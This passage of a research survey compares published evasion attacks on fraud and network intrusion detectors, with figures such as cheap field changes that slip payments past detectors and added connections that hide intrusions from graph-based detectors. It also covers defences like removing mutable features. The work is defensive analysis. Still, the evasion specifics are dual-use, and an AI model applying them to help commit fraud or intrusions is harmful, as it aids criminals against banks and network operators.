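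The attacks had no limit on the number or size of changes, so a success rate of 100% means only that every application had a valid disguise, possibly one that needed many or large changes. The researchers assumed that loan officers would mainly check ten of the 20 original fields. With the four fields frozen, ZOO changed about two of those ten per application and HopSkipJump about five. In one case, changing only the answer about the applicant's current account lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. A lender could stop that disguise by verifying the answer with the applicant's bank.

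Cartella and colleagues then ran the whole process on a production system for an undisclosed use case. They used a surrogate model to plan 44 altered fraudulent transactions and submitted them to the real model. It scored 35 of them (80%) lower than the originals but automatically accepted only six (13.6%). With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly range from about 6% to 27%.

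This rare evidence from a real system shows that lowering a fraud's score is much easier than lowering it enough to evade detection. It doesn't show how much less effective an attack becomes when moved from a surrogate to its target, because the 100% and 13.6% figures come from different data. The researchers expect a surrogate attack aimed at a lower score to succeed more often.

### Cheap changes to online payments

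A budget in dollars gives a better idea of which evasions would be profitable for a fraudster. On the IEEE-CIS payment data, Kireev and colleagues let the attacker change only the card type, email domain and device type. Averaged over undefended logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet models, the attack succeeded in 45% of cases with a $10 budget and 57% with a $30 budget.

At the paper's prices, the $10 budget covers a new email domain and a new device, which together cost $0.30, but not a new card, which costs $20. Nearly half of the frauds therefore evaded detection for no more than 30 cents, and allowing a new card raised the success rate by only 11 or 12 percentage points. It is less clear why the rate was higher still, at 68.2%, with no limit on spending, since a $30 budget already covers the $20.30 cost of changing all three fields once. The unlimited search may have changed the same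 field more than once, with a charge each time.

The averages combine very different results for different models. Almost every fraud could get past TabNet, at an average profit of $125, while the average profit against the least profitable model to attack was about $10. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower than against TabNet. But logistic regression was only 62% accurate on a test where guessing gives 50%, compared with 77% for TabNet and 83% for XGBoost. The attack may have failed more often against logistic regression because that model had learned little from the three fields, or from the data as a whole.

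The profit figures include the full payment as the attacker's gain and exclude the cost of failed attempts, so they are upper estimates. In a further test, the attacker could also raise the payment amount at a cost of one dollar per dollar added, and the results hardly changed.

Zeng and colleagues found almost no valid flips on this dataset with the mask in place, but their attack couldn't switch categories, so it couldn't have made any of these three changes.

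### When every query is a real fraud

Most of these attackers can test a way of evading the detector before using it, but a card thief usually can't, because each test is itself an attempted fraud. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured the attacker's budget in attempts and counted every failure against the attacker.

FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For each attempt, the program receives the known values of fields it can't change and sets the values of the fields it controls. It gets a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if it doesn't, and adjusts its future choices accordingly. FRAUD-RLA needs no training data, surrogate model or transaction history. The detector combines a random forest or a neural network with a rule that blocks payments with the most extreme values of any feature.

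For comparison, the researchers built imitation attacks, which copy the statistical pattern of genuine payments but don't learn from their failures. The table gives average success rates on simulated card payments. In some rows, the attacker neither knows nor controls the features computed from the customer's history, the terminal's history or both.

| Detector | Hidden from the attacker | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation attack |
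|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Nothing | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | Terminal history | 12% | 28% | 53% | 57% |
| Random forest | Customer history | 32% | 57% | 74% | 66% |
| Random forest | Both | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | Nothing | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | Terminal history | 64% | 85% | 91% | 60% |
| Neural network | Customer history | 79% | 90% | 92% | 75% |
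| Neural network | Both | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

Each figure is an average over all attempts since the first, so it understates how well the program does by the end. In the first row, the program succeeded in 37% of its first 1,000 attempts (370) and 75% of its first 4,000 (3,000). It therefore succeeded in 2,630 of the last 3,000, or 88%, which is slightly better than imitation.

To reach that result, the program failed 255 times in its first 300 attempts and about 1,000 times overall. Each attempt uses new values for the fixed and hidden fields, as if the fraudster had a new card, and nothing stops the attacker after repeated failures. If each failure used up a $20 card, the price Kireev and colleagues assumed, the failures would cost about $20,000, or just under $7 per successful fraud. Many fraudsters would find it harder to obtain and lose 1,000 cards without the bank noticing the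 pattern than to pay for them.

The random forest missed 18% of frauds before any attack. With both histories hidden, FRAUD-RLA raised that to only 28%, even after 4,000 attempts. The neural network started with almost the same detection rate but missed 97% of frauds under attack. In that network, the few remaining transaction fields seem to have outweighed a suspicious history, and FRAUD-RLA quickly found values that exploited this.

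The researchers balanced their datasets, so half of the payments were fraudulent. They report a precision of 95% and a detection rate of 82% for the random forest, which works out to a false-positive rate of about 4%. At that rate, a bank would get far too many alerts. A stricter threshold would reduce them but also make evasion easier, so these results could understate the risk.

Lunghi and colleagues also used the anonymised credit-card data from 2013, in which most columns are mathematical mixtures of the original fields. They chose at random which columns the attacker controlled. With a quarter of the columns fixed and half of them hidden, the success rate over 4,000 attempts was 64% against the random forest and 96% against the neural network. These figures are useful for comparing the models, but a thief could not set the mixed columns directly. The experiments also left out categorical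 fields, delays before the attacker learns the outcome and limits on how often a card can be used. For these reasons, the researchers don't regard FRAUD-RLA as an immediate threat to real systems.

### Moving every field at once

The same anonymised data can make a detector look vulnerable for reasons that have little to do with real fraud. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used FGSM to attack logistic regression, and moving all 30 fields of each fraud by 2.2 units cut the detection rate from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that this model missed, a random forest also missed 34.

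The 94% transfer rate covers only frauds that had already evaded the first model, so it isn't the attack's success rate against the random forest. The budget is also unrealistic, because 28 of the fields are anonymised mixtures that an attacker can't adjust separately.

Fok and colleagues also found that steps larger than 2.2 did not reduce detection further. They suggest that large changes may make the frauds unrealistic, but that can't explain a plateau in logistic regression. Its score is a weighted sum, so each further step in the right direction should lower the score until every fraud gets through. A limit in the attack software is a more likely cause, so the worst case for this budget is probably worse than 56%.

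### Why the results differ so much

The next table gives the results in the same terms. Its false-positive rates are estimates, most of them calculated from the published precision and detection rates. The table leaves out Kireev and colleagues, who report accuracy but not detection rates.

| Test | What the attacker chooses | Budget | False-positive rate | Detected before | Detected under attack |
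|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carminati and colleagues, random forest | Amount and time | 5–20 transfers per victim | At most 1% | 96% | 37–40% |
| Carminati and colleagues, logistic regression | Amount and time | 5–20 transfers per victim | At most 1% | 46% | 0–2% |
| Cartella and colleagues, XGBoost | 16 of 20 loan fields | No limit | About 50% | 91% | 0% |
| Lunghi and colleagues, random forest | Transaction fields, histories hidden | 4,000 attempts | About 4% | 82% | 72% |
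| Lunghi and colleagues, neural network | Transaction fields, histories hidden | 4,000 attempts | About 4% | 81% | 3% |
| Fok and colleagues, logistic regression | All 30 fields | 2.2 units per field | About 0.8% | 92% | 56% |

How much a model relies on features an attacker can change explains much of the variation in how far detection falls. The simulated card payments show this most clearly because the data and the random forest stay the same while the attacker loses control of some features. The best imitation attack's success rate fell from 86% to 57% when the attacker couldn't control the terminal's history, to 66% without control of the customer's history, and to 26% without control of either. But an attacker who can change only a few features can still evade a model that gives them enough weight. Two nearly free changes disguised many of the IEEE-CIS payments.

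How far detection falls also depends on the type of model. Random forests held up better than neural networks in both studies that compared them directly. Logistic regression was the easiest model to evade on the bank transfers but much harder to evade than TabNet on the IEEE-CIS payments. These results differ partly because Carminati and colleagues included frauds that the model would have missed without an attack, while Kireev and colleagues counted only those it had caught. Logistic regression was a weak detector in both cases even without an attack, so neither result is a good reason to choose or avoid it.

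Access to the victim's history probably helps an attacker, but no study here isolates its effect. Attackers who had a month of history got 60–63% of their transfers past a random forest, while FRAUD-RLA got 28% through without any. The data and detectors differ, so the history may account for only part of the gap. On the simulated payments, letting the program see the two sets of historical features, but not change them, made no difference. Lunghi and colleagues point out that the simulator generates customers and terminals independently, which makes such knowledge less useful than it might be in practice. History would be more useful to an attacker who could use it to set the amount and time of a transfer, as in the attack on the bank.

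### Do real fraudsters adapt?

Real fraudsters seem to know less than the attacker who has a victim's full transaction history. In a doctoral thesis, Lunghi (2025) used industrial data to model how fraudsters' actions depend on what they could know, and found that they know little about the cards they steal. Earlier work cited in the FRAUD-RLA paper by Lunghi and colleagues found that most fraudsters' first payment with a stolen card doesn't seem to reflect the cardholder's previous behaviour. Such thieves resemble the attacker who can't see transaction histories, but they lack a program that learns from thousands of attempts.

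Companies that run fraud detectors expect fraudsters to respond to them. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in production at Amazon that combines several risk scores and adapts over time, on the assumption that its past decisions influence what fraudsters do next. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar problem at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, where fraudsters change tactics before the company has confirmed which earlier payments were fraudulent. A short burst of fraud can also cause losses before the detector is next retrained. On data from a production system, the paper's method detected one such burst as it emerged.

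Both accounts support the idea that fraud changes faster than models do, but neither measures how much of the change is deliberate evasion. Fraud patterns also shift when criminals obtain a new batch of cards or customers start using a new kind of payment, and a fall in the detection rate looks the same in each case. A bank could learn more by comparing the fraud it receives just before and just after it changes a rule. For example, if payments begin to cluster just below a new amount limit, fraudsters have probably noticed the limit.

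## How far does detection fall in intrusion detectors?

Published results for intrusion detectors vary at least as much as those for fraud detectors. In one recent test, a random forest still caught 99.7% of malicious flows after the attacker altered them, while in another, a random forest caught 53%. The attackers in the two tests faced different limits, and the detectors used different features.

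### Altering known attacks within a fixed budget

The higher figure comes from Zaro, who used about 1.7 million flows from the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, most of them benign. The malicious flows belong to six families. Denial of service (DoS) overloads a server, and distributed denial of service (DDoS) does the same from many machines at once. The other four are password guessing, botnet traffic, attacks on web applications, and port scans, which look for open services. The largest family has 171,634 flows and the smallest has 104.

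Zaro trained a random forest, XGBoost, a convolutional network and a transformer, and set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of benign flows. Each of the five runs used a different random seed, which changed the training data, the test data and the models' starting points. Before any attack, all four detectors caught at least 99.9% of malicious flows. This baseline is inflated because near-identical flows from one attack session could appear in both the training and the test data.

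The simulated attacker could change the 42 mutable features. It could change a typical feature by a factor of up to about 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and up to about 5 at ε = 0.5. The table shows the share of altered flows that each detector still caught.

| Attack | ε | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Random changes | 0.5 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
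| PGD planned on a surrogate | 0.5 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 75.8% | 97.4% |
| White-box PGD | 0.2 | – | – | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| White-box PGD | 0.5 | – | – | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| SimBA, using the detector's scores | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| SimBA, using the detector's scores | 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |
| Search around the trees' split points | 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% | – | – |
| Search around the trees' split points | 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | – | – |

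At ε of 0.2 or below, the worst result was 99.7% for both tree ensembles, 94.6% for the transformer and 90.9% for the convolutional network. At 0.5, the two networks lost much of their ability to detect attacks, while the trees stayed above 99%. Random changes of the same size did little harm to any detector, so the networks failed because the attack changed each feature in the right direction. The convolutional network's 18.7% is an average over runs that ranged from 7.1% to 31.5%.

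DoS and DDoS flows dominate these averages. When Zaro gave each attack family equal weight, worst-case detection at the smaller budget fell to 84.7% for the convolutional network and 88.4% for the transformer, but stayed above 99% for the trees. The two neural networks were weakest on botnet traffic and web attacks.

Worst-case detection was lower when Zaro trained three of the detectors on earlier flows and tested them on later ones, at about 98% for the trees and 80.3% for the convolutional network. Operators should give these lower figures more weight, because a deployed detector always processes traffic newer than its training data.

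### An exact check on the trees

Zaro's exact solver is a stricter test that also covers changes to several features at once. Zaro applied it to up to 200 flows per family in each run. A flow has a certificate if the solver proves that no combination of allowed changes gets it past the detector.

| Model | ε | Flows with a certificate | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
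| XGBoost | 0.2 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The two columns differ because the solver left 49 flows undecided across all runs. It found 55 real evasions. The trees' good results therefore can't be due to a weak search, although the certificates apply only to these 42 features and these budgets. An attacker who can raise a feature a hundredfold, or who controls the machine that replies, has options outside the solver's search.

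The result surprised Zaro, since earlier researchers had evaded tree ensembles with attacks designed for them. One possible explanation is that many of the trees' splits use the server's replies and TCP flags, which the attacker couldn't change. Zaro didn't test this, but if it is correct, the same trees could do much worse with different features.

### Flows that contradict themselves

Most of the altered flows in the main experiment could not have existed. Zaro checked eight arithmetic relations between features, such as the rule that bytes per second equal total bytes divided by duration. Every unaltered test flow satisfied all eight. After the attacks, an average of 74% to 93% of flows broke a relation that involved a changed feature, depending on the attack and the budget. The average was still 74% to 81% at the smallest budget, which changes a typical feature by less than a fifth.

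The attack worked about as well when it had to follow the rules, even though many of its earlier flows had been invalid. Zaro reran the experiment and recalculated the dependent features after every step. Under SimBA at ε = 0.5, the convolutional network caught 20.7% of flows instead of 18.7%, the transformer caught 65.6% instead of 66.7%, and the trees' detection rates moved by about 0.1 percentage points. None of these differences was statistically significant.

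The share of invalid rows is a poor guide to how much a careful attacker could do, as with the loans in FraudBench. Zaro's repaired flows may still not match any real sequence of packets, because eight relations don't cover every constraint on packets.

### Attacks that were missing from training

Zaro originally planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for new ones, as some researchers do when they lack examples of unknown attacks. Zaro left real attack families out of training only to confirm that the substitute worked. But detectors whose performance had hardly changed on altered flows missed most flows from the families left out, and this became the main subject of the paper.

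For each family, Zaro retrained the detectors on benign traffic and the other five families, reset the threshold to the same 1% target, and measured how much of the excluded family they detected.

| Missing family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
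| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

DDoS was the only attack that every detector easily detected when it was left out of training, probably because its heavy traffic resembles the DoS traffic that remained. But when DoS was left out and DDoS remained, the neural networks missed about 96% of DoS flows.

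Chance also had a large effect on the results. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans in two runs but only 23% to 26% in the other three, so its 48.1% average isn't close to the result of any single run. The figures in the botnet and web-attack rows are even less certain because each run tested only 221 botnet flows and 32 web-attack flows.

Testing a detector on altered attacks measures something different from testing it on new kinds of attack. An altered flow starts from an attack the detector already recognises, and the attacker's limited budget keeps it close to that attack. If the detector catches it, the boundary between malicious and benign traffic is reasonably far from the known attack. A new kind of attack may be nowhere near the known ones. Password guessing, for instance, consists of many short logins that can look more like ordinary use than like a flood, and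 training mostly on floods does not teach a model to separate those logins from ordinary ones. XGBoost could therefore catch 99.7% of altered known attacks but only 4.2% of unseen password guessing.

A detector that is better at resisting altered attacks won't necessarily catch more attacks from unseen families. The two tree ensembles were equally robust to alteration, but the random forest caught nearly twice as many unseen attacks as XGBoost. The transformer was more robust than the convolutional network but slightly worse on unseen families. The tree ensembles did better than the neural networks on both measures, although four models are too few to establish a general relationship.

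Detectors that learn only from benign traffic did worse in Zaro's test, even though every attack is new to them by design. An isolation forest caught 10.5% of attack flows on average and an autoencoder caught 4.6%. Both ranked attacks as more unusual than most benign traffic, but at a 1% false-positive rate, an attack triggers an alert only if it looks stranger than nearly all benign flows, many of which are odd but harmless. Zaro also tried tree ensembles that learned each attack family separately and flagged flows they could not confidently classify as benign. This raised XGBoost's average on unseen families to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's to 67.0%.

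Zaro found the gap again when it tested three of the detectors, in three runs each, on a second benchmark, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The random forest caught at least 99.8% of altered attacks and 83.3% of unseen ones. For XGBoost the figures were 99.1% and 71.0%, and for the convolutional network 96.3% and 28.5%.

An attacker with a small budget may gain more by switching to an unfamiliar technique than by disguising a familiar one. Against XGBoost, the best disguises at ε = 0.2 got about 0.3% of flows through, while an unseen password-guessing tool would have got about 96% through. However, a different technique may not achieve the attacker's goal, since a port scan can't replace a flood, and the operator can add the new attack to the training data after discovering it.

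### Where tree ensembles do badly

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for the internet of things (IoT), networks of devices such as cameras and sensors. One of these detectors, a random forest, caught 53% of altered flows. The test used a surrogate attack much like the earlier one on botnet traffic that elShehaby and Matrawy criticised.

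Their detectors use 13 features. The attacker directly controls the duration of a flow and the numbers of packets and bytes sent. Five more features, such as packets per second, follow from those three. The other five, which stay fixed, are the numbers of packets and bytes in the reply, the protocol and the two port numbers.

The attack moves a malicious flow towards the average benign flow. It begins with a small step, tries all seven combinations of the three features, and checks whether the surrogate classifies any of the results as benign. If not, it takes a larger step, up to a limit of ten. The attacker then sends the altered flow to the real detector without any feedback from it.

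| Detector | Average detection rate under attack | Range across four types of surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 49% | 47–51% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 50–55% |
| Random forest | 53% | 49–56% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 53–69% |

The first of these models classifies a flow by the most similar examples in its training data. Before the attack, all four models had detection rates and precision above 90%. Detection of some attacks fell much more than the average. On BoT-IoT, one of the two benchmarks, XGBoost's detection of DDoS fell from 100% to 14%. On ToN-IoT, the other benchmark, it fell from 96% to 38%, and all four models' detection of backdoor traffic fell from over 90% to under 10%.

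Very small delays were often enough. On ToN-IoT, the average change in duration ranged from 0.10 to 1.05 seconds, depending on the attack and the model, and many flows got past the surrogate at the first step. For DoS traffic, the attack mostly changed only the duration.

Half a second can still be a big change for a short flow. Suppose a flow sends 10 packets in 0.1 seconds, or 100 packets per second. Adding half a second makes the flow last six times as long and cuts its rate to about 17 packets per second. The delay changes four of the 13 features, because the duration also determines three rates. It also weakens a flood, since each connection now sends its packets at a sixth of the speed. The attacker would have to open more connections to do the same damage, and the detection rates don't account for this extra work.

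These results could overstate how far detection would fall in a real attack. The attacker trained the surrogate on the other half of the same benchmark, an advantage similar to the one elShehaby and Matrawy object to in the botnet experiment. The attack also produces only flows that have already fooled the surrogate. If the table counts only those flows, the detectors would have caught a larger share of all attempts than it shows.

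Debicha and colleagues report precision but not the false-positive rate. With roughly equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, a precision just above 90% could mean a false-positive rate as high as about 11%. An operator who needed a rate of 1% would have to raise the detector's threshold, which would let more altered flows through.

### XGBoost against a language model

XGBoost also did badly in Atif and Ali (2026), *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, which compares it with RoBERTa, a fairly small language model. They converted each flow into a line of text listing its feature names and values, then trained a small set of weights added to RoBERTa to separate attacks from benign traffic. They used a version of UNSW-NB15, a benchmark recorded at an Australian university.

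The attack needs no access to either detector. It moves each of 23 of the 29 features a fixed share of the way towards its average in benign traffic. If a malicious flow has 1,000 bytes and the benign average is 100,000, moving 20% of the way raises the count to 20,800. Atif and Ali report F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, so the detection rates below are calculated from their F1 scores and false-positive rates.

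| Share of the way to the benign average | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 10% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| 15% | 53.2% | 92.2% |
| 20% | 45.1% | 94.5% |
| 30% | 59.2% | 92.2% |
| 40% | 69.9% | 80.6% |
| 50% | 63.2% | 90.3% |
| 70% | 49.0% | 86.7% |

The false-positive rate was 0.6% for XGBoost and 0.8% for RoBERTa throughout, because the attack did not alter benign flows. RoBERTa's higher detection rate under attack therefore did not come from flagging everything.

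XGBoost's detection fell by more than 40 percentage points between a 10% and a 15% move, then partly recovered as the changes grew. Because a tree's score changes in jumps, a flow can leave one region the model treats as malicious and later enter another. No single row of the table therefore fully measures the risk. An attacker who chose the best strength for each flow would do at least as well as in the row with the lowest detection, and probably better.

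RoBERTa's advantage is less certain than the table suggests. Atif and Ali trained it only once, and they chose the final version partly by its results on 4,000 flows from the pool they later used for the evaluation. The attack may also have suited RoBERTa, because it moves flows towards the average benign values of 23 features. When a flow reaches those averages, RoBERTa still flags it, while XGBoost lets it pass. Benign traffic is so uneven that its average may not resemble any real benign flow, so moving towards it may not be a good way to fool RoBERTa. A search that used RoBERTa's own scores would be a fairer test. Zaro's transformer caught 98.8% of flows after random changes, but 66.7% after a search that used its scores.

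RoBERTa's speed is another obstacle, because XGBoost processed about 5,800 times as many flows per second. RoBERTa held up better against altered attacks but performed worse on an unfamiliar network. After training on UNSW-NB15, both models caught 87% of attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but XGBoost flagged 27% of benign flows and RoBERTa flagged 78%. When Atif and Ali instead trained the models on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested them on UNSW-NB15, both caught less than 4% of attacks.

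### Why the results for trees disagree

Zaro's attackers had the best information of the three, and they achieved the least.

| Test | Features that change | Limit on each flow | How the attacker plans | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaro | 42 of 82 | About 1.9 times for a typical feature | Queries the detector's scores | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Debicha and colleagues | 8 of 13 | Ten steps towards the benign average | Tests on a surrogate | 53% | 64% |
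| Atif and Ali | 23 of 29 | 70% of the way to the benign average | Doesn't test | – | 45% |

This pattern is probably due to the size of the changes or to the features. The attacker's knowledge can't explain it, because Zaro's searches could query the detector without limit and the exact solver had access to every split in the trees.

Zaro's budget limits the factor by which each feature can change, so a very short or very small flow stays short or small. The other two attacks move features towards the benign average, however far away it is. In the examples above, the duration grew sixfold and the byte count almost 21-fold, both more than Zaro allowed for a typical feature even at ε = 0.5.

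The detectors also differed in how many features the attacker couldn't change. Zaro's trees had 40, including the size of the victim's replies, TCP flags and initial window sizes, which describe how much data each machine is ready to receive. The IoT detectors had five. XGBoost in Atif and Ali's test had six, all categories such as the protocol, so the attack could also change the numeric features of the victim's replies. A real attacker usually couldn't do this, so the 45% may be too pessimistic.

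But Atif and Ali removed the server's TCP flags, the window sizes, the packet lengths and the time-to-live counter because these can reveal which test machine produced a flow. In a benchmark where certain machines send all the attacks, a model can appear very accurate by learning to recognise those machines. Some of the fixed features in Zaro's data are of the same kind, so the trees' resistance may depend partly on details of the test network that an operator wouldn't have. Retraining Zaro's trees without the flags and window sizes, then repeating the exact check, would show how much.

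Early experiments had already produced both kinds of result. Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, let an attacker change 23 of the 196 columns in UNSW-NB15 by any amount. Gradient-boosted trees missed more than 98% of the altered flows under all four attacks, while a random forest missed between 10% and 46%. Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, review an experiment in which Apruzzese and colleagues changed the duration, bytes and packets of botnet flows, nearly the same three quantities as in the IoT test. The random forest's detection rate fell from 97% to 34%.

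These older figures can't be compared directly with Zaro's because they come from other data and weren't measured at a common false-positive rate, but they make it hard to call tree ensembles robust in general. The boosted trees failed even though the attacker controlled only 12% of the columns, probably because nothing limited how much the attacker could change the values in those columns.

### Hiding an attack by adding connections

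Some detectors build a graph of the whole network, with machines as nodes and connections as edges, and flag connections that don't fit the overall pattern instead of judging each flow separately. To evade them, an intruder can leave the malicious connection unchanged and add harmless-looking ones around it. The budget is the number of added connections.

Zhao and Hassan (2026) tested this on three detectors, Argus, Euler and VGRNN, in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They attacked only connections that a detector had already flagged. An attack succeeded if the detector no longer flagged the malicious connection and didn't flag the added ones either. The LANL data come from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where testers had staged break-ins, and the OpTC data come from a simulated company network.

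| Detector and data | Flagged attack connections | Hidden with 2 added | With 5 | With 10 | With 20 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus, LANL | 352 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Euler, LANL | 407 | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGRNN, LANL | 371 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Argus, OpTC | 1,053 | 14.2% | 52.4% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Euler, OpTC | 1,059 | 31.7% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
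| VGRNN, OpTC | 96 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 62.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% |
| Argus, CIC-IDS2017 | 145 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGRNN, CIC-IDS2017 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In six of the eight combinations of detector and dataset in the table, 20 or fewer extra connections hid every attack that the detector had caught. The table omits four other combinations because the detector flagged no attacks even without the extra connections. These are Euler on CIC-IDS2017 and all three detectors on a fourth dataset, recorded on a university campus.

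Argus on CIC-IDS2017 is the only case in which the attack never worked, but it is not a good model for other detectors. Its average precision on that dataset was close to zero, so it could barely tell attacks from ordinary connections. In a separate comparison with shared data preparation, it flagged 21% of the benign connections in CIC-IDS2017. A detector that raises so many false alerts can be hard to evade but of little use.

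An intruder who already controls a machine on the network can easily add the connections, and 20 more would hardly stand out among millions. Choosing them is harder because the attack follows the detector's gradient, so the intruder would need a copy of the model or a good surrogate. Zhao and Hassan treat their figures as the minimum number of connections needed for evasion, and a less informed attacker would probably need more.

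Zhao and Hassan also built a much simpler detector, GIDS-Lite, which has no graph model to attack in this way. It describes each connection with numbers for the two machines and their past contact, and flags connections that don't fit the main patterns in its training data. Because the model is simple, they could calculate exactly the smallest change that would let each detected attack evade it, measured in standard deviations of the features. The median was 1.8 on CIC-IDS2017, 1.9 on OpTC, 3.3 on LANL and 12.4 on the campus data. On CIC-IDS2017, changes of up to two standard deviations cut the detection rate by 78 percentage points.

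Those costs apply to an attacker who can change every number, including the ones that identify the two machines. When Zhao and Hassan allowed changes only to the record of past contact, such as how often the machines had connected before, the median cost rose from 1.8 to 7.7 on CIC-IDS2017 and from 1.9 to 4.7 on OpTC. On the campus data, 98% of the detected attacks then couldn't evade detection at any budget. An intruder can't freely rewrite a machine's identity, so the higher costs are probably closer to those of a real attack.

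## Does it help to remove or harden the features attackers can change?

The simplest defence is to drop every mutable feature from the model. If a detector's score depends only on features the attacker can't change, a fraudulent payment and every disguised version of it get the same score. Any fraud the detector flags stays flagged, so its minimal evasion cost is infinite and the survival curve S(B) stays at 1 for every budget. However, the model loses any information about fraud that the dropped features contained.

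### The price in accuracy

Kireev and colleagues measured how much detectors lose without mutable features by setting all of them to zero during both training and testing. They used the IEEE-CIS payments, a set of Twitter accounts that included bots, and HomeCredit, a set of home loan applications.

| Dataset | Mutable features | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without mutable features | Accuracy of guessing | Share of the gain over guessing that remains |
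|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 4 of 19 | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% | 99% |
| IEEE-CIS | Card type, email domain, device type | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% | 73% |
| HomeCredit | 28 of 33 | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% | 31% |

Removing the features attackers can change barely reduces accuracy on Twitter bots, so Kireev and colleagues didn't try any other defence on that dataset. On HomeCredit, it leaves a model that is little better than guessing. On the payment data, removing only three fields lowers accuracy by seven percentage points. A bank can't tell from these accuracies how many more frauds it would miss at a false-positive rate of 1%.

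A model that uses no features that attackers can change already resists every attack the threat model allows, so any other defence is worth using only if it is more accurate. Some defences are less accurate. When Kireev and colleagues trained a model on IEEE-CIS to withstand attackers with $30 to spend, it lost so much accuracy that dropping the three fields attackers could change would have been better.

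At their prices, $30 is enough to change all three fields. If an attacker can set the mutable fields to anything, no detector can do better than the best one that doesn't use them. For any detector that uses the three fields, we can build a second that flags a payment exactly when the first would flag it with every possible combination of card type, email domain and device. The second detector doesn't depend on the values the thief chose. It catches every fraud that the first still catches under attack, and it raises no false alarm that the first wouldn't raise. Keeping mutable features can therefore help only if some changes cost more than the attacker can or will pay.

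### When the attacker finds another way

The guarantee also depends on the bank being right about which features attackers can change. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues tested a similar guarantee on detectors of malicious PDF files. They looked for conserved features, which an attacker can't change without breaking the file's malicious function, and identified eight among the 6,087 features of one detector.

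EvadeML is a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a file, then checks that the result still does harm. This detector resisted it on only 16 of 100 test files when using all its features, but on all 100 when using only the eight conserved features. However, the eight-feature version missed 11% of ordinary malicious files at a false-positive rate of 4%, which Tong and colleagues consider impractical.

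Tong and colleagues then attacked a different PDF detector by exploiting a bug in the software that computed its features. The files still contained the conserved elements, but the software no longer detected them. A version of the detector that relied on those features alone failed on every file. A version that kept the other features and was trained on simulated attacks resisted 98% of the time. A bank faces the same risk if it treats the customer's phone as a feature attackers can't change and a thief takes over the phone.

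### Removing only some features

Since dropping everything can be so expensive, an operator might remove only the features that are easiest to change. elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS*, rate each feature of a network flow from 0 (very hard to change) to 1 (easy). The score is the geometric mean of five parts:

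PS = (s₁ · s₂ · s₃ · s₄ · s₅)^(1/5)

The first part is 0 for protocols, addresses and ports, on the grounds that changing them would break the connection or the attack. The second is lower for features with few possible values. The third falls from 1 towards 0.5 as the number of correlated features rises. The fourth is 0 for replies that the attacker can't influence, and the fifth is 0.5 for averages and similar features that depend on the whole flow.

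For example, suppose the mean size of the attacker's packets is correlated with two other features. The third part of its score is 0.5 + 0.5/2² = 0.625, the fifth is 0.5, and the other three are 1. The score is therefore (0.625 × 0.5)^(1/5), or about 0.79, which is below the 0.87 that elShehaby and Matrawy use as the cut-off for highly changeable features.

They then kept only features that scored 0, which left 25 of 47 in the UNSW-NB15 benchmark and 38 of 88 in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. After retraining on these features, a random forest's F1 score barely changed, from 0.9607 to 0.9585 on the first and from 0.9999 to 0.9998 on the second. Retraining was important, because when they instead replaced the removed features with average values in an already trained random forest, its detection rate on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 fell from 100% to 95.1%.

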